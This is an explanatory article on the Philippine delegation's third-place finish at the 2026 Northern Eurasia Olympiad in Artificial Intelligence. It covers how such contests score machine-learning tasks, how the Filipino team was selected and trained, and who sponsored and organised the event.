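# The Philippines' Third Place at the 2026 Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

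## The contest and the olympiads around it

Twelve Filipino high school students competed in the 2026 Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI), and the Philippines came third among the national delegations, behind Russia and Romania. The contest ran on 3 and 4 May 2026, according to *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* (2026), a report on the news site DitoSaPilipinas.com. Ateneo de Manila University, which hosts the programme that selected the students, announced the ranking on 3 June in a release that Asia Research News published as *Philippines among top 3 nations in AI Olympiad*.

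The contestants worked alone, and the organisers scored them individually. A delegation is the group of students who entered for one country. The country ranking compares the average of each country's three best scores.

NEOAI developed around the larger International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI). The first IOAI took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, but none from the Philippines.

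### What contestants do

Science olympiads are yearly international competitions for secondary school students, which the IOAI's *About* page describes as intended for the "4-6 best high school students from each participating country". The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where students write proofs. The programming contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), whose 2026 rules give contestants three tasks and five hours on each of two days. Their programs must compute the correct answer for every input the judges try, within a time limit. Problems in both contests have complete solutions that a judge can recognise.

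Tasks at an AI olympiad seldom have a complete solution. The contestant builds a model, which is a program that learns from examples. The contestant chooses its general design, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match the examples. Suppose the task is to sort photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. The contestant receives training data, which here are thousands of photographs with correct labels. The model must then label a hidden test set, a separate group of photographs whose labels the organisers withhold. These labels have to stay hidden because a model can memorise its training examples and still fail on a new leaf.

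A metric turns the model's answers on the test set into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it can mislead. If 95% of the leaves are healthy, a model that labels every leaf healthy is 95% accurate but finds no diseased ones. Task-setters may then prefer a metric such as the F1 score, which combines the share of diseased leaves the model finds with the share of leaves it flags that are diseased. That model's F1 score would be zero. Part of a contestant's skill is understanding the metric and building a model to do well on it.

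Organizers usually hold back a second dataset as well. Under the IOAI (2025) rules for its Beijing edition, contestants may submit solutions during the contest and see how each scores on a validation set. The final score comes from the separate test set, and contestants learn it only afterwards. Someone who keeps adjusting a model until its validation score peaks may have fitted it to the quirks of those few examples, and will then drop when the final scores come out.

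Raw metrics differ from task to task, so organisers have to convert them before adding them up. The formula in the 2025 IOAI rules is

normalised score = 100 × (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline).

The baseline is the score of a simple solution that the organisers usually hand out with the task. The maximum is the best contestant's score or nine-tenths of the score of the Scientific Committee's own solution, whichever is higher. In the worked example that accompanies the formula, a submission has an accuracy of 85%, compared with 60% for the baseline, 95% for the committee's solution and 90% for the best contestant. Nine-tenths of 95% is 85.5%, so the best contestant sets the maximum, and the submission earns 25/30 of the points, or 83.33. If the best contestant had reached 95%, the same submission would have earned 71.43. Points are a poor basis for comparing contests from different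 years because they depend on the baseline and the maximum for each task.

The IOAI's individual contest lasts two days, with six hours and usually three tasks each day. In Beijing, the students worked in one hall on identical machines, with the same graphics processors for training models. They had access to a short list of websites, and the organisers recorded their screens. They wrote their programs in Python with the standard professional libraries. They could also start from certain pretrained models, which others had already trained on a large body of data, and adapt them to the task.

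### Medals, levels and accreditation

At an IOAI, at least half of the contestants win a medal, though usually not many more than half. The gold cutoff is the highest score reached by at least one-twelfth of contestants, and gold and silver together go to at least a quarter. The ratio of gold to silver to bronze is therefore about 1:2:3. A field of 240 would receive 20 gold medals, 40 silver and 60 bronze, with a few more if students tie at a cutoff. Bronze thus goes to students in the upper half of the field but outside the top quarter, not to whoever finishes third. A contestant without a medal still receives an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the others did better.

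The IOAI's regulations advise regional contests to follow the same distribution, which explains why Ateneo's release places the Filipino students in "equivalent" gold, silver and bronze tiers. These are the tiers their ranks would fall into under that convention. According to the release, all twelve received certificates from Central University and the AI Alliance, the two Russian bodies that organise NEOAI.

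The IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI* describes four levels of competition. National olympiads select and train a country's students. Subregional contests cover clusters of neighbouring or otherwise connected countries, such as the United States and Canada. Regional olympiads cover a continent or more, and the IOAI itself is the global level and sets rules for the others. The four regions are Africa, the Americas, Europe, and Asia and Oceania. Their borders roughly follow the United Nations' regional groups, with adjustments for time zones and convenience. Both the Philippines and Russia belong to Asia and Oceania, whose regional contest is the Asia-Pacific Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (APOAI).

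The IOAI's board accredits one organisation to represent each country and choose its team. The selection contests must be open to students across the country and cannot be run for profit. If two organisations apply for the same country, the board urges them to agree and picks one if they don't. It can withdraw accreditation, for instance if the selection has serious irregularities or the country misses two IOAIs in a row. Good News Pilipinas' *Philippines Opens Search for First National Team to World AI Olympiad* identifies the Business Insights Laboratory for Development (BUILD) at Ateneo as the Philippines' sole accredited coordinator.

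Accreditation determines who may represent a country, not how good its students are, and it is common. At the IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) on 30 June, the organisers counted 124 accredited countries and territories, plus seven in a separate programme for newcomers, whose students solve a simplified version of the contest with hints. Of these 131, 106 had registered for the 2026 IOAI, including the Philippines.

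Accreditation for the IOAI also covers the regional and subregional contests, but the IOAI's limits on team size do not apply to them. A country sends up to four students to the IOAI, or eight in years when the board allows a second team. At NEOAI, the Philippines entered twelve students, and Russia had 60 on site.

### NEOAI and the Russian selection

In the months after the first IOAI, organisers in four parts of the world set up the first regional contests, including NEOAI. The regulations of the IOAI (2025) list NEOAI's initiators as Ekaterina Protsko, Alexander Gushchin and Meri Khusainova, together with Central University, a private university in Moscow, and the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies.

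The IOAI reported in *Northern Eurasia OAI 2025* (2025) that the 2025 edition ran from 6 to 11 May, partly on site and partly online, and had eight tasks. Its 89 participants came from Russia, Mongolia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The 2026 edition had 224 competitors, about two and a half times as many, according to Ateneo's release. That total matches the AI Alliance's count of 60 students on site and 164 candidates from 17 countries in the other rounds.

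For the Russian students, the two-day contest also decided who would represent Russia at the IOAI in August. AI Alliance Russia's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026) describes a training camp at SberUniversity, the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The 60 participants, from 23 Russian cities, solved 12 problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and heard 13 lectures. At the end, the organisers named the eight members of the national team. All 60 had already come through a three-day qualifying round, according to AI Alliance Russia's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026). The Russian students entered the contest during this camp, so the Filipino students were competing against the shortlist for a team that went on to finish first at the IOAI.

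Gushchin, one of NEOAI's initiators, is also head coach of the Russian national team, and the camp's problems came from Gushchin and the coaching staff. The IOAI does not allow team leaders to have worked on that year's Scientific Committee, which is responsible for the tasks. NEOAI invited coaches from other countries onto its committee, so the Russians may not have been the only task-setters. Still, students who have trained with a task-setter may know that person's habits, which could have helped the Russian team. Any such advantage would affect Russia's first place much more than the order of the countries below it.

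Students outside Russia competed under different conditions. According to Central University's page for the *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*, they could take part online, or at a special venue if their country organised one. Each student registered individually and filled in a questionnaire about background and experience, while an official representative could register a country or organisation as a whole. This arrangement is harder to supervise than a single hall with identical machines. For its regional contests, the IOAI's regulations recommend letting more countries take part even where differences in format "may create some imbalances in the awarding process".

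### Why the Philippines could enter

The contest is named for the region where it originated, but students from elsewhere, including the Philippines, may enter. The first regional olympiads were all open to any country, and the IOAI's regulations allow the organisers of later ones to admit guest teams. Central University advertised the 2026 edition to students from "Northern Eurasia and partner countries". The IOAI went further in a March 2026 notice, *Northern Eurasian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (NEOAI) 2026*, which declared the contest open to all interested participants and asked national organisers to publicise it so that students could use it for practice.

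Many others accepted. Ateneo's list of participants includes Romania, Serbia and Cyprus, which the IOAI counts as European, as well as Iran and Malaysia. The timing suited anyone preparing for the summer olympiads. The Philippines' own regional contest, APOAI, followed on 27 June, as the Inquirer reported in *Filipino students win 4 medals in Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad*, and the IOAI came in the first week of August.

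Because entry was open, NEOAI ranked whichever countries chose to come, rather than the countries of one region as a regional championship usually does. Some countries sent a full delegation, and others had a few independent entrants. Third place means third among the countries that took part, and it cannot be read as a position in Northern Eurasia or in Asia.

The contest's place in the IOAI system has also become less clear. In 2025 the regulations listed Northern Eurasia among the regional olympiads. The IOAI's current classification has no such region and no contest called NEOAI, but it lists a Northern Eurasian Competition in Artificial Intelligence (NECAI) among the subregional contests. The four countries of the 2025 edition, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Mongolia, now all fall under Asia and Oceania, so a contest built around them would fit only at the subregional level. The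 most likely explanation is that NEOAI was renamed, but this is an inference, since the AI Alliance was still using the old name in August 2026.

### The hosts and their backers

Large Russian companies back both organisers. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, announced the AI Alliance at a forum on artificial intelligence, and TASS reported its six founding members: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail (now VK), the oil company Gazprom Neft, the telecoms operator MTS, and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. AI Alliance Russia lists the same six. A longer list from the Moscow research university Skoltech includes, among others, the steelmaker Severstal and the petrochemical company Sibur. Gref described the project as a public-private partnership, with a deputy prime minister as the partner on the government side. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the alliance's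 supervisory board, is also first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board.

Central University's closest ties are to T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff Bank. In *A university that puts your goals and experience first*, the university lists T-Bank first among its more than 50 partner companies, ahead of VK, the classified-advertising site Avito and the security firm Kaspersky. The university's rector sat on Tinkoff's management board for 11 years and became deputy chairman, according to Startup Village's *Evgeniy Ivashkevich*. In July 2024 the university and the bank announced a joint laboratory for fundamental AI research (T-Bank, 2024).

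Some of these backers are under Western sanctions. The US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April 2022 and on Gazprom Neft in January 2025. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's assets and bar Americans from dealing with it.

The organisers also have close ties to the IOAI. Protsko is secretary of the IOAI's International Board and heads the olympiad programmes at Central University. The IOAI's chair, Elena Marinova, opened the 2026 NEOAI camp with a video address. In 2027 Central University and the AI Alliance are to host APOAI, the Philippines' regional contest, in Russia and at venues in the other participating countries.

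The form of Russia's participation in the IOAI has changed since 2024. The IOAI's list of founding participants includes "team Letovo" (Letovo is a school in Moscow) but not Russia. By June 2026 Russia was registered under its own name, as was Ukraine.

### A second international olympiad

The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) is a separate contest from the IOAI, despite their similar initials. Its organizer is the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), an institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia. UNESCO's name does not distinguish the two contests, because IRCAI works under UNESCO's auspices and the 2026 IOAI had UNESCO's patronage.

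The second IAIO drew 98 students from 24 countries and ended in Ljubljana on 27 February 2026, IRCAI reported in *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). It includes more theory than the IOAI. Students answered questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science in one round, and in the other they programmed solutions to sustainability problems on Zindi, an online platform for data science contests. The medals followed a similar convention, with 9 gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze, so just under half the students won one. Vietnam is to host the next edition in 2027.

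The IAIO also has a European offshoot, the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which first took place in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, from 14 to 19 July 2026 and followed IAIO standards. It drew 94 contestants from 24 countries, and a Ukrainian student, Roman Mielamud, won it, according to the Ukrainian olympiad site UOI in *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026). Despite its name, it is not the IOAI's regional contest for Europe, which has yet to be announced.

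## How the Philippine team was chosen and trained

The Philippines chose its contestants through IOAI Philippines (IOAI PH), a national competition that Ateneo BUILD ran for the first time in early 2026. BUILD is a research laboratory in Ateneo's school of management that develops software and helps students start companies. IOAI's *Countries & territories* lists BUILD as the accredited body for the Philippines. BUILD organised the selection, trained the students and managed the delegations. Martin Gomez, the executive director of IOAI PH, also led the team at the IOAI.

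Some countries choose their IOAI teams without a separate AI contest. Romania, which came second at NEOAI, draws its team from award winners in its national olympiads in mathematics, informatics, linguistics and other subjects. Malaysia uses the national rounds for the international olympiads in mathematics, programming and linguistics. Students chosen this way usually have years of practice with hard problems. A new contest can reach other students, but the organisers have to find them and teach them more.

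### The selection rounds

Asia Research News' *Open call for Pinoy HS students to compete in world AI olympiad* invited students in Grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) from any public, private or science high school to register by 25 January 2026.

Under the published schedule, registered students first took the National Eliminations, between 31 January and 8 February. This round tested logic and scientific reasoning, and the organisers meant it for good problem-solvers, including those who had never programmed. Those who passed went on to the semi-finals on 14 and 15 February and the national finals on 22 and 23 February. These rounds were more technical, and their syllabus eventually included machine learning, AI ethics and computer vision (getting programs to interpret images). The organisers did not announce which round would cover which topic. A selection bootcamp followed on 7 and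 8 March.

The number of students who entered is unknown. Ateneo did not give it in its call for entries or in its announcements of the NEOAI, APOAI and IOAI results. Juan Mateo Desuasido was one of 15 finalists who qualified for selection to the final team of four, according to his school, Brent International School Manila, in *Congratulations to Juan Mateo Desuasido*. This is the only figure available for any stage of the selection.

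Fifteen is a normal size for a final group. In Singapore, organisers chose ten of the top 60 students in the national AI olympiad for a week-long residential bootcamp in June, according to the host, Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026). But the size of the Philippine group is a poor guide to its strength, which depends partly on how many students entered. The Philippines' programming olympiad publishes more of its numbers. The schedule in NOI.PH's *2026 Elimination Round* has places for 40 semi-finalists, 40 finalists and a delegation of 30 to the Asia-Pacific contest.

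### From fifteen finalists to a team of four

IOAI PH entered twelve students at NEOAI in May, eight at APOAI in June and four at the IOAI in August. The APOAI line-up in AlphaGalileo's *Team Philippines wins gold, places 6th overall at first Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad* (2026) includes seven of the NEOAI students and one newcomer, Sean Marcus N. Castillo. All four members of the IOAI team had been at NEOAI. In total, thirteen different students competed across the three contests, which would fit a pool of fifteen.

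The four were Juan Mateo J. Desuasido, Theo Lorenzo T. Bustamante, Ellison Matthew S. Ang and Jhareign S. Solidum. The best evidence of when IOAI PH picked them is a post that Brent International School Manila (2026) published in May, soon after NEOAI. The school reported that Desuasido, then in Grade 9, had earned a place at all three international contests by coming third in the national rankings, and that the final Team Selection Round had ended that month. Selection therefore continued for about two months after the March bootcamp, and IOAI PH settled the team of four in May or shortly afterwards.

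NEOAI came at the start of that month, so its results could have counted toward the selection. The IOAI allows countries to choose their teams through multinational contests, as long as each contestant declares in advance which country they will represent. But neither Ateneo nor Brent mentioned NEOAI as part of the selection, and Brent attributed Desuasido's place to the national rankings.

IOAI PH also cannot have chosen its team of four on NEOAI results alone. Eight of the twelve finished in the equivalent medal tiers there, but only two of them, Desuasido and Bustamante, made the team. The other two members, Ang and Solidum, had finished lower. IOAI PH may have used NEOAI as one score among several, or only as practice. APOAI almost certainly came too late to affect the selection. Noe Nathan Y. Arreza won a gold medal there and was not on the IOAI team.

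### What the training covered

The organisers planned a training period from April to June. If they kept to this, the twelve had been through the March bootcamp and about a month of training when they sat NEOAI.

Ateneo later gave a longer figure, saying in *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* (AlphaGalileo, 2026) that BUILD guided the team over ten months. Ten months before the IOAI was October 2025, well before registration closed, so the figure probably includes the time BUILD spent setting up the programme. Students had at most a little over six months between the first elimination round and the IOAI.

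The bootcamps covered machine learning theory, computer vision, natural language processing (work with text), audio processing and what Ateneo called "VRAM constraint optimization", or getting a model to train within limited graphics memory. BUILD also provided cloud computers for tests and supervised exam conditions.

Models train on graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once. The processor keeps the data it is using in its own memory, called VRAM, and a program that needs more VRAM than the card has will usually stop with an error. Training takes far more memory than the finished model does. Each adjustable number in a model typically occupies four bytes. During training, the processor also stores a correction for that number and, under the most common method, two running averages of earlier corrections. This comes to 16 bytes per number, so a model with a billion of them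 needs 16 gigabytes, plus space for the intermediate results each example produces.

A contestant can reduce this memory use by having the program process fewer examples at a time or store numbers in two bytes instead of four. Freezing a pretrained model and training only a small addition to it often saves the most. The program stores no corrections or averages for the frozen numbers, so a billion of them occupy 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and ten million new trainable numbers add only 0.16 gigabytes.

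Small batches can slow training down, rounded numbers can make it unstable, and a mostly frozen model may adapt poorly to an unusual task. IOAI contestants all have the same hardware, so they can't avoid these compromises by using a bigger graphics card. They have to judge quickly which compromise will hurt their score least, and that takes practice on real machines. For students without a powerful computer at home, access to BUILD's machines may have been as useful as the lectures.

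### Who paid

Students paid nothing to take part in IOAI PH. The IOAI requires national contests to be free, though it allows a small, affordable fee in exceptional cases.

Asia Research News listed Joy-Nostalg, Times Paint and the Tiu family among the sponsors of the NEOAI entry, with support from the Analytics and AI Association of the Philippines. The same three also sponsored the APOAI entry. NEOAI was cheap to enter because the Filipinos could compete without flying to Russia.

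The IOAI could have cost much more. Under its rules, teams normally pay for their own flights, visas and insurance, plus a registration fee that covers food and lodging, so BUILD's call for entries had asked for partners to help with travel and registration. But the IOAI covered the Philippine team's travel, lodging, meals and registration, according to AlphaGalileo. Government support came through the Office of the President, the Office of the Executive Secretary, the Department of Education and the science department's education institute, though Ateneo did not specify what each contributed. The Desuasido family and the company Dashlabs.ai joined the earlier local supporters.

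### The twelve and their schools

Half of the NEOAI delegation came from the Philippine Science High School System, a group of state-run schools that admit students by competitive examination. The other half came from six private schools.

| School | Type | NEOAI contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine Science High School, CALABARZON Region Campus | State, selective | Theo Lorenzo T. Bustamante, Ryan James L. Alfaro, Noe Nathan Y. Arreza |
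| Philippine Science High School, Main Campus | State, selective | Troy Dylan T. Serapio, Ellison Matthew S. Ang |
| Philippine Science High School, Central Luzon Campus | State, selective | Tristan Japheth L. Marquez |
| Brent International School Manila | Private, international | Juan Mateo J. Desuasido |
| De La Salle University–Dasmariñas High School | Private, Catholic | Daphne Eunice U. Acena |
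| Grace Christian College | Private, Protestant | Conrad Jeffrey C. Tan |
| St. Scholastica's Academy of Marikina | Private, Catholic | Aretha Cai Faustine M. Sy |
| University of Mindanao Ilang High School | Private, non-sectarian | Jhareign S. Solidum |
| Stanford Online High School | Private, based in the United States | Almond Rose M. Obedoza |

None of the twelve attended an ordinary public high school, although most Filipino students do. Castillo, who joined for APOAI, was also from the Central Luzon campus of the Philippine Science High School.

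Most of the schools were also near Manila. Five of the students attended schools in CALABARZON, the region just south and east of the capital, four in Metro Manila, and one in Central Luzon, to the north. Solidum's school is in Davao City, on the southern island of Mindanao, and Obedoza studied online. No school from the Visayas, the central islands, was represented. Some students may have grown up far from their schools, since the science high schools take boarders.

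### Equal access in practice

The organisers aimed to give students from all 17 regions an equal chance to qualify, mainly through free entry, online platforms and a first round that required no coding. They also publicised the contest outside the capital. SunStar, a newspaper group with readers in Cebu and Davao, published the announcement on its site as *Open call for Pinoy HS students to compete in world AI olympiad*. Student groups at Ateneo de Naga, Xavier University and Ateneo de Zamboanga promoted the eliminations in southern Luzon and Mindanao. Clubs at Mapúa, a private university in Manila, and at the Main Campus of the Philippine Science High School also promoted them.

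These measures removed only some obstacles. All five of those groups belonged to private universities or to the science high school system, so they could more easily reach students like the ones who eventually qualified. Anyone who learned of the contest from Good News Pilipinas' 16 January report had only nine days to register. Online rounds save provincial students the trip to Manila, but they still need a computer and a reliable connection.

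The timetable was probably harder still on beginners. Someone who had never programmed could do well in the eliminations, but the semi-finals began six days after that round closed and the finals two weeks after. The organisers promised mentoring to bridge the gap in technical skills, but only to finalists. The IOAI instead suggests that national olympiads make basic training the second of four stages, before the in-depth work. Students who already knew some machine learning from school, a club or private lessons therefore had a large advantage in the rounds that determined who would receive mentoring.

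It is uncertain whether this explains the make-up of the delegation. Public school students may have entered in large numbers and been eliminated in the technical rounds, which would call for earlier teaching, or few may have heard of the contest, which would call for better publicity. Only a breakdown of entrants by region and type of school would show which was the greater problem. Twelve students is also a small group, so one or two different results in February could have changed the overall pattern.

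The pattern also appears in other olympiads. All of the top five in the national nuclear science olympiad in April 2026 came from the Philippine Science High School System, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. However, they came from five different campuses, including one in the Cordillera region and one in the Eastern Visayas, while the six at NEOAI came from three campuses in and around the capital. The 2025 programming olympiad team was a little more mixed. Daily Guardian's *Championing Filipino Talent* lists two of its four members from the science system's Main Campus, one from a private school and one from an ordinary national high school. Students from ordinary national high schools can therefore reach an international team in a subject closely related to AI.

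## What the contestants had to solve

The tasks from the 2026 NEOAI do not appear to be public. In late May 2026, three weeks after the contest, IOAI's *Educational Resources*, a page of past problems for students to practise on, linked to the 2025 NEOAI tasks but not the 2026 ones. The organisers and Ateneo have described the new tasks only in outline. The tasks published by the IOAI and several smaller contests give much better evidence of how such tasks work.

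### The subjects of the tasks

Ateneo listed the subjects as machine learning, computer vision and audio processing in its release on Asia Research News. Before the contest, Central University had advertised machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. The two lists need not conflict, since the university wrote only that the tasks "may include" those areas. The committee may have replaced language with audio or set a speech problem that involved both, or Ateneo may have left something out. BUILD had covered audio in its bootcamps, which was worthwhile in any case because the first round of the IOAI in August included an audio problem, according to AI Alliance Russia.

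The Philippine news report *PH Secures 3rd Place Finish In Global AI Olympiad* adds that the contest tested theoretical knowledge as well as engineering. According to Central University, students developed models and submitted solutions, which the organisers scored with "objective metrics", so there was probably no written theory paper like the one at the IAIO. Theory would have helped a student choose a good model but earned no points by itself.

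Experts from Central University designed the eight tasks for the 2025 edition. The tasks covered machine learning, computer vision and data analysis. To see them, the IOAI directs readers to Kaggle, an online platform for machine learning contests.

Eight tasks from the 2025 regional olympiads circulate among students preparing for these contests. In one, contestants repair a copy of BERT, a Google language model, in which the lists of numbers that represent words have been corrupted. In another, they mark out cartoon characters in a picture, pixel by pixel. In a third, they use a table of data to work out new columns that help a model make better predictions. NEOAI's tasks also number eight, but collections of these problems connect them with the Asia-Pacific olympiad too, so it is uncertain which of them NEOAI set, if any.

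### One task from start to finish

The stages of a task are easiest to follow in a simple one. yxlow07's *2nd AICC Competition Editorials (Unofficial)* explains how to solve a fill-in-the-blank problem from another AI contest. Each example is a piece of text with a gap and four options for filling it. An invented example is "She forgot her umbrella and came home ___", with the options "wet", "early", "hungry" and "tall".

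A sensible contestant starts with a baseline that takes a few minutes to write, such as a program that always picks the first option. If the correct answers are spread evenly, its accuracy will be about 0.25. Submitting it confirms that the program reads the data properly and writes its answers in the format the judges expect. It also gives the contestant a score to improve on.

The key idea in yxlow07's solution is to turn each question into four complete sentences, one for each option. A pretrained language model can already tell, roughly, which sentences sound natural. The contestant adapts it to read one sentence and produce one number, with higher numbers for better sentences. A standard formula called softmax then converts the four numbers into probabilities:

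probability of an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all four options),

where e is the constant 2.718... The model answers with the most probable option.

At first the scores are unreliable, because the model has not yet practised this task. The contestant therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the examples with known answers, so that the correct options become more probable. For the umbrella sentence, the scores might change like this:

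| Option | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 1.2 | 33.8% | 4.0 | 89.4% |
| early | 1.5 | 45.6% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| hungry | 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| tall | −1.0 | 3.7% | −1.0 | 0.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model would have answered "early" and scored nothing for this question. Afterwards it answers "wet". Training is meant to reduce the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. In the example, the loss falls from 1.08 to 0.11. Training uses the loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. If "wet" rose only from 34% to 40%, the answer would still be wrong, but the loss would fall, showing that the model had improved.

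Next, the contestant has to find out whether the model works on sentences it was not trained on. With 1,000 labelled sentences, a student might train on 800 and keep back 200 for this test. If the model gets 99% of the 800 right but only 70% of the 200, it has largely memorised its training examples. The student could then train for less time or choose a different model.

The contestant then submits either a file of predictions or the program itself. The judges only have to compare a file with the correct answers, but running the program themselves lets them keep even the test questions secret and stop anything that runs too long. At the 2025 IOAI, some tasks required a notebook, a document of program code that the judges ran on their own server. Central University's description of NEOAI fits either method.

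The small version of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model from Microsoft, took about five minutes to run on a laptop's graphics processor and scored 0.97 on the contest's leaderboard. The large version scored 1.0. Both versions needed little code and scored much higher than guessing would.

Olympiad tasks are usually harder than the fill-in-the-blank problem. If many contestants can score 1.0 with a standard method, the task can't separate the best contestants from the competent ones, so task-setters look for problems where the standard method fails or add limits that rule it out.

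### The provisional score

The provisional score comes from the validation set and the final score from the hidden test set. Contestants may not have to submit again for the final score. CodaLab's *AINL-Eval 2025* (2025) describes a contest in which the platform copied contestants' earlier submissions and scored them on the test data. The IOAI has published separate training, validation and test sets for five of its six individual tasks from 2025.

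Trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest provisional score is a form of overfitting. It makes the model look better than it is, even when none of the versions is an improvement. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and the validation set has 200 questions. Its measured accuracy will typically be off by 2.8 percentage points by chance. If a contestant submits 20 different versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the luckiest will probably score about 85%. That version's score on a hidden test set of 2,000 questions will most likely fall to within a point of 80%. A rival who submitted only one model, with a true accuracy of 82%, might be three points behind on the provisional score but would finish about two points ahead on the hidden test set.

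In practice the effect is usually smaller, because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. It still matters when contestants' scores are close. Organisers can reduce it by limiting the number of submissions or using a larger validation set.

Contestants can also protect themselves by relying on their own checks, such as cross-validation. The student divides the 1,000 labelled sentences into five groups of 200 and trains the model five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each sentence is then used once to test a model that wasn't trained on it. Testing on 1,000 sentences instead of 200 reduces the typical error of the estimate from 2.8 points to about 1.3. Training takes five times as long, so a model that took five minutes to train now takes 25.

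Submitting more often does not reliably raise a score. Kattis' *AI-olympiadens Final 2025 Upsolving* lists practice standings for the final of a Scandinavian AI olympiad. The leader made one attempt at each of the four tasks, while the runner-up made 40 attempts in all. Another participant submitted 28 times to one task and earned 3.9 points out of 100. The practice took place after the contest, so the leader may already have known good solutions.

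### Time and computing power

Time limits can change what counts as a good solution. *IOAI 2025 Day 2* (2025), from a repository of IOAI solutions, summarises a task in which contestants had to cut a small rectangle out of each photograph of a wild animal so that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, could recognise the animal from that rectangle alone. The rectangle could cover at most 6.25% of the photograph. There were 700 test images, and the whole program had to finish in less than eight minutes.

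Each image measured 224 by 224 pixels, so the largest permitted square was 56 by 56. Simply cropping this square from the centre would fail whenever the animal stood to one side. Trying every position would mean testing 169 positions across and 169 down, or 28,561 squares per image, in addition to the other permitted rectangles. For 700 images, that makes about 20 million squares, and CLIP would have to process more than 41,000 of them a second to finish in time.

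One way to save time is to search in two steps. The program first runs CLIP on the whole photograph to identify the animal. It then tries a coarse grid of 49 squares, spaced 28 pixels apart, and picks the one where CLIP is most confident of the same animal. Finally, it tries 24 more squares nearby. This takes 74 CLIP runs per image, or about 108 a second for the full set, which is far more manageable. The search may miss a better rectangle between the grid points, and it fails if CLIP misidentified the animal in the whole photograph. Contestants had the same CLIP model that the judges used, so they could measure before submitting how often these failures occurred.

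Other limits concern the size of the models contestants may use. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), from an IOAI solution repository, outlines a guessing game from the first day of the same olympiad. A large language model on the judges' server had to guess a secret word from a list, and contestants had to build sequences of up to ten hints from a fixed set, such as "box", "weapon" or "fire". They could use pretrained language models to choose the hints, but only ones with fewer than a billion parameters. Points depended on how confidently the guesser identified the word, so a solution could earn partial credit. The repository's first solution earned about 16 points.

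A contestant could use one of these small models as a substitute for the judges' guesser. The program would try each hint, keep the one that led the small model to give the secret word the highest probability, and then look for a second hint to add to it. Picking ten hints from 100 this way takes 955 trials, while comparing every possible group of ten would take about 17 trillion. But hints that work on the small model may not work on the judges' guesser, which is another kind of overfitting that contestants would discover only by submitting.

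Contestants also have limited time. With six hours for three problems, as at the IOAI, they have an average of two hours per problem. If a cross-validated experiment takes 25 minutes, a contestant who runs them one at a time can run four and have 20 minutes left to read the problem and write the program. Choosing which experiments to run is therefore a large part of the skill.

The daily time limits, submission limits and hardware for NEOAI's contestants are not public. Hardware would have mattered most to students working online. If the 2026 contest ran on Kaggle, which gives users a limited number of hours on graphics processors, a student with an ordinary laptop could have competed on similar terms to the others. If contestants had to supply their own machines, the cloud computers that BUILD provided for tests would have been an advantage.

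### The Russian camp's twelve problems

The Filipino students competed for two days, but the Russians' programme was much longer. AI Alliance Russia says the whole camp, which had 12 problems, lasted 140 hours, or almost six days. If its 30-odd hours of competition rounds had all been held on the two international days, students would have competed for over 15 hours a day, so the Russians almost certainly had other rounds that the Filipinos did not take part in.

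The online contestants and the Russians at the camp probably solved at least some of the same problems. Ateneo reported that Desuasido came 17th "globally" out of 224 contestants, behind only Russian and Romanian students. This total includes the 60 Russians at the camp. Ranking the two groups together would make little sense unless they had solved the same tasks. The simplest explanation is that everyone solved a shared set on 3 and 4 May and the Russians then solved more problems to decide their national team.

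AI Alliance Russia did not say whether all the contestants solved the same problems. It called the international part "preliminary rounds" in May and "remote stages" in August. In August it also mentioned a three-day qualifying round for the Russians, whereas Ateneo described two days. The online contestants may have solved a related set of problems, or the organisers may have combined results from different rounds. Either would make the ranking harder to interpret, especially the gap between the Russian students and everyone else.

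If the shared rounds took place on 3 and 4 May, they came near the start of the camp, which Central University had advertised for 2 to 8 May. The Russians would then have heard few of the camp's 13 lectures before they competed against the Filipinos, so the camp itself would have given them little advantage, though their earlier training may have helped.

### From metrics to points

Desuasido finished with 365.79 points, but neither Ateneo nor the organisers have published the maximum or the rule for calculating points. On the Kattis scoreboard, the leader earned 96.25, 100, 90.15 and 69.53 on the four tasks, totalling 355.93 out of 400. A score close to Desuasido's would therefore be very high in a contest with four such tasks, but more ordinary in a longer one.

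If each NEOAI task was also worth 100 points, there must have been at least four. The table shows what a score of 365.79 would mean for several possible numbers of tasks.

| Number of tasks | Maximum score | Share earned by 365.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 61% |
| 8, as in 2025 | 800 | 46% |
| 12, as at the Russian camp | 1,200 | 30% |

The best guess is that NEOAI had six tasks. Central University designed it to reflect the structure of the leading AI competitions, and the IOAI sets three tasks on each of two days. If there were four tasks, the contestant in 17th place earned 91% of the points, which is possible only if the tasks were fairly easy for the strongest students. Twelve tasks are unlikely because they would have taken too long. This reasoning depends on each task being worth 100 points, and NEOAI may have used another scale.

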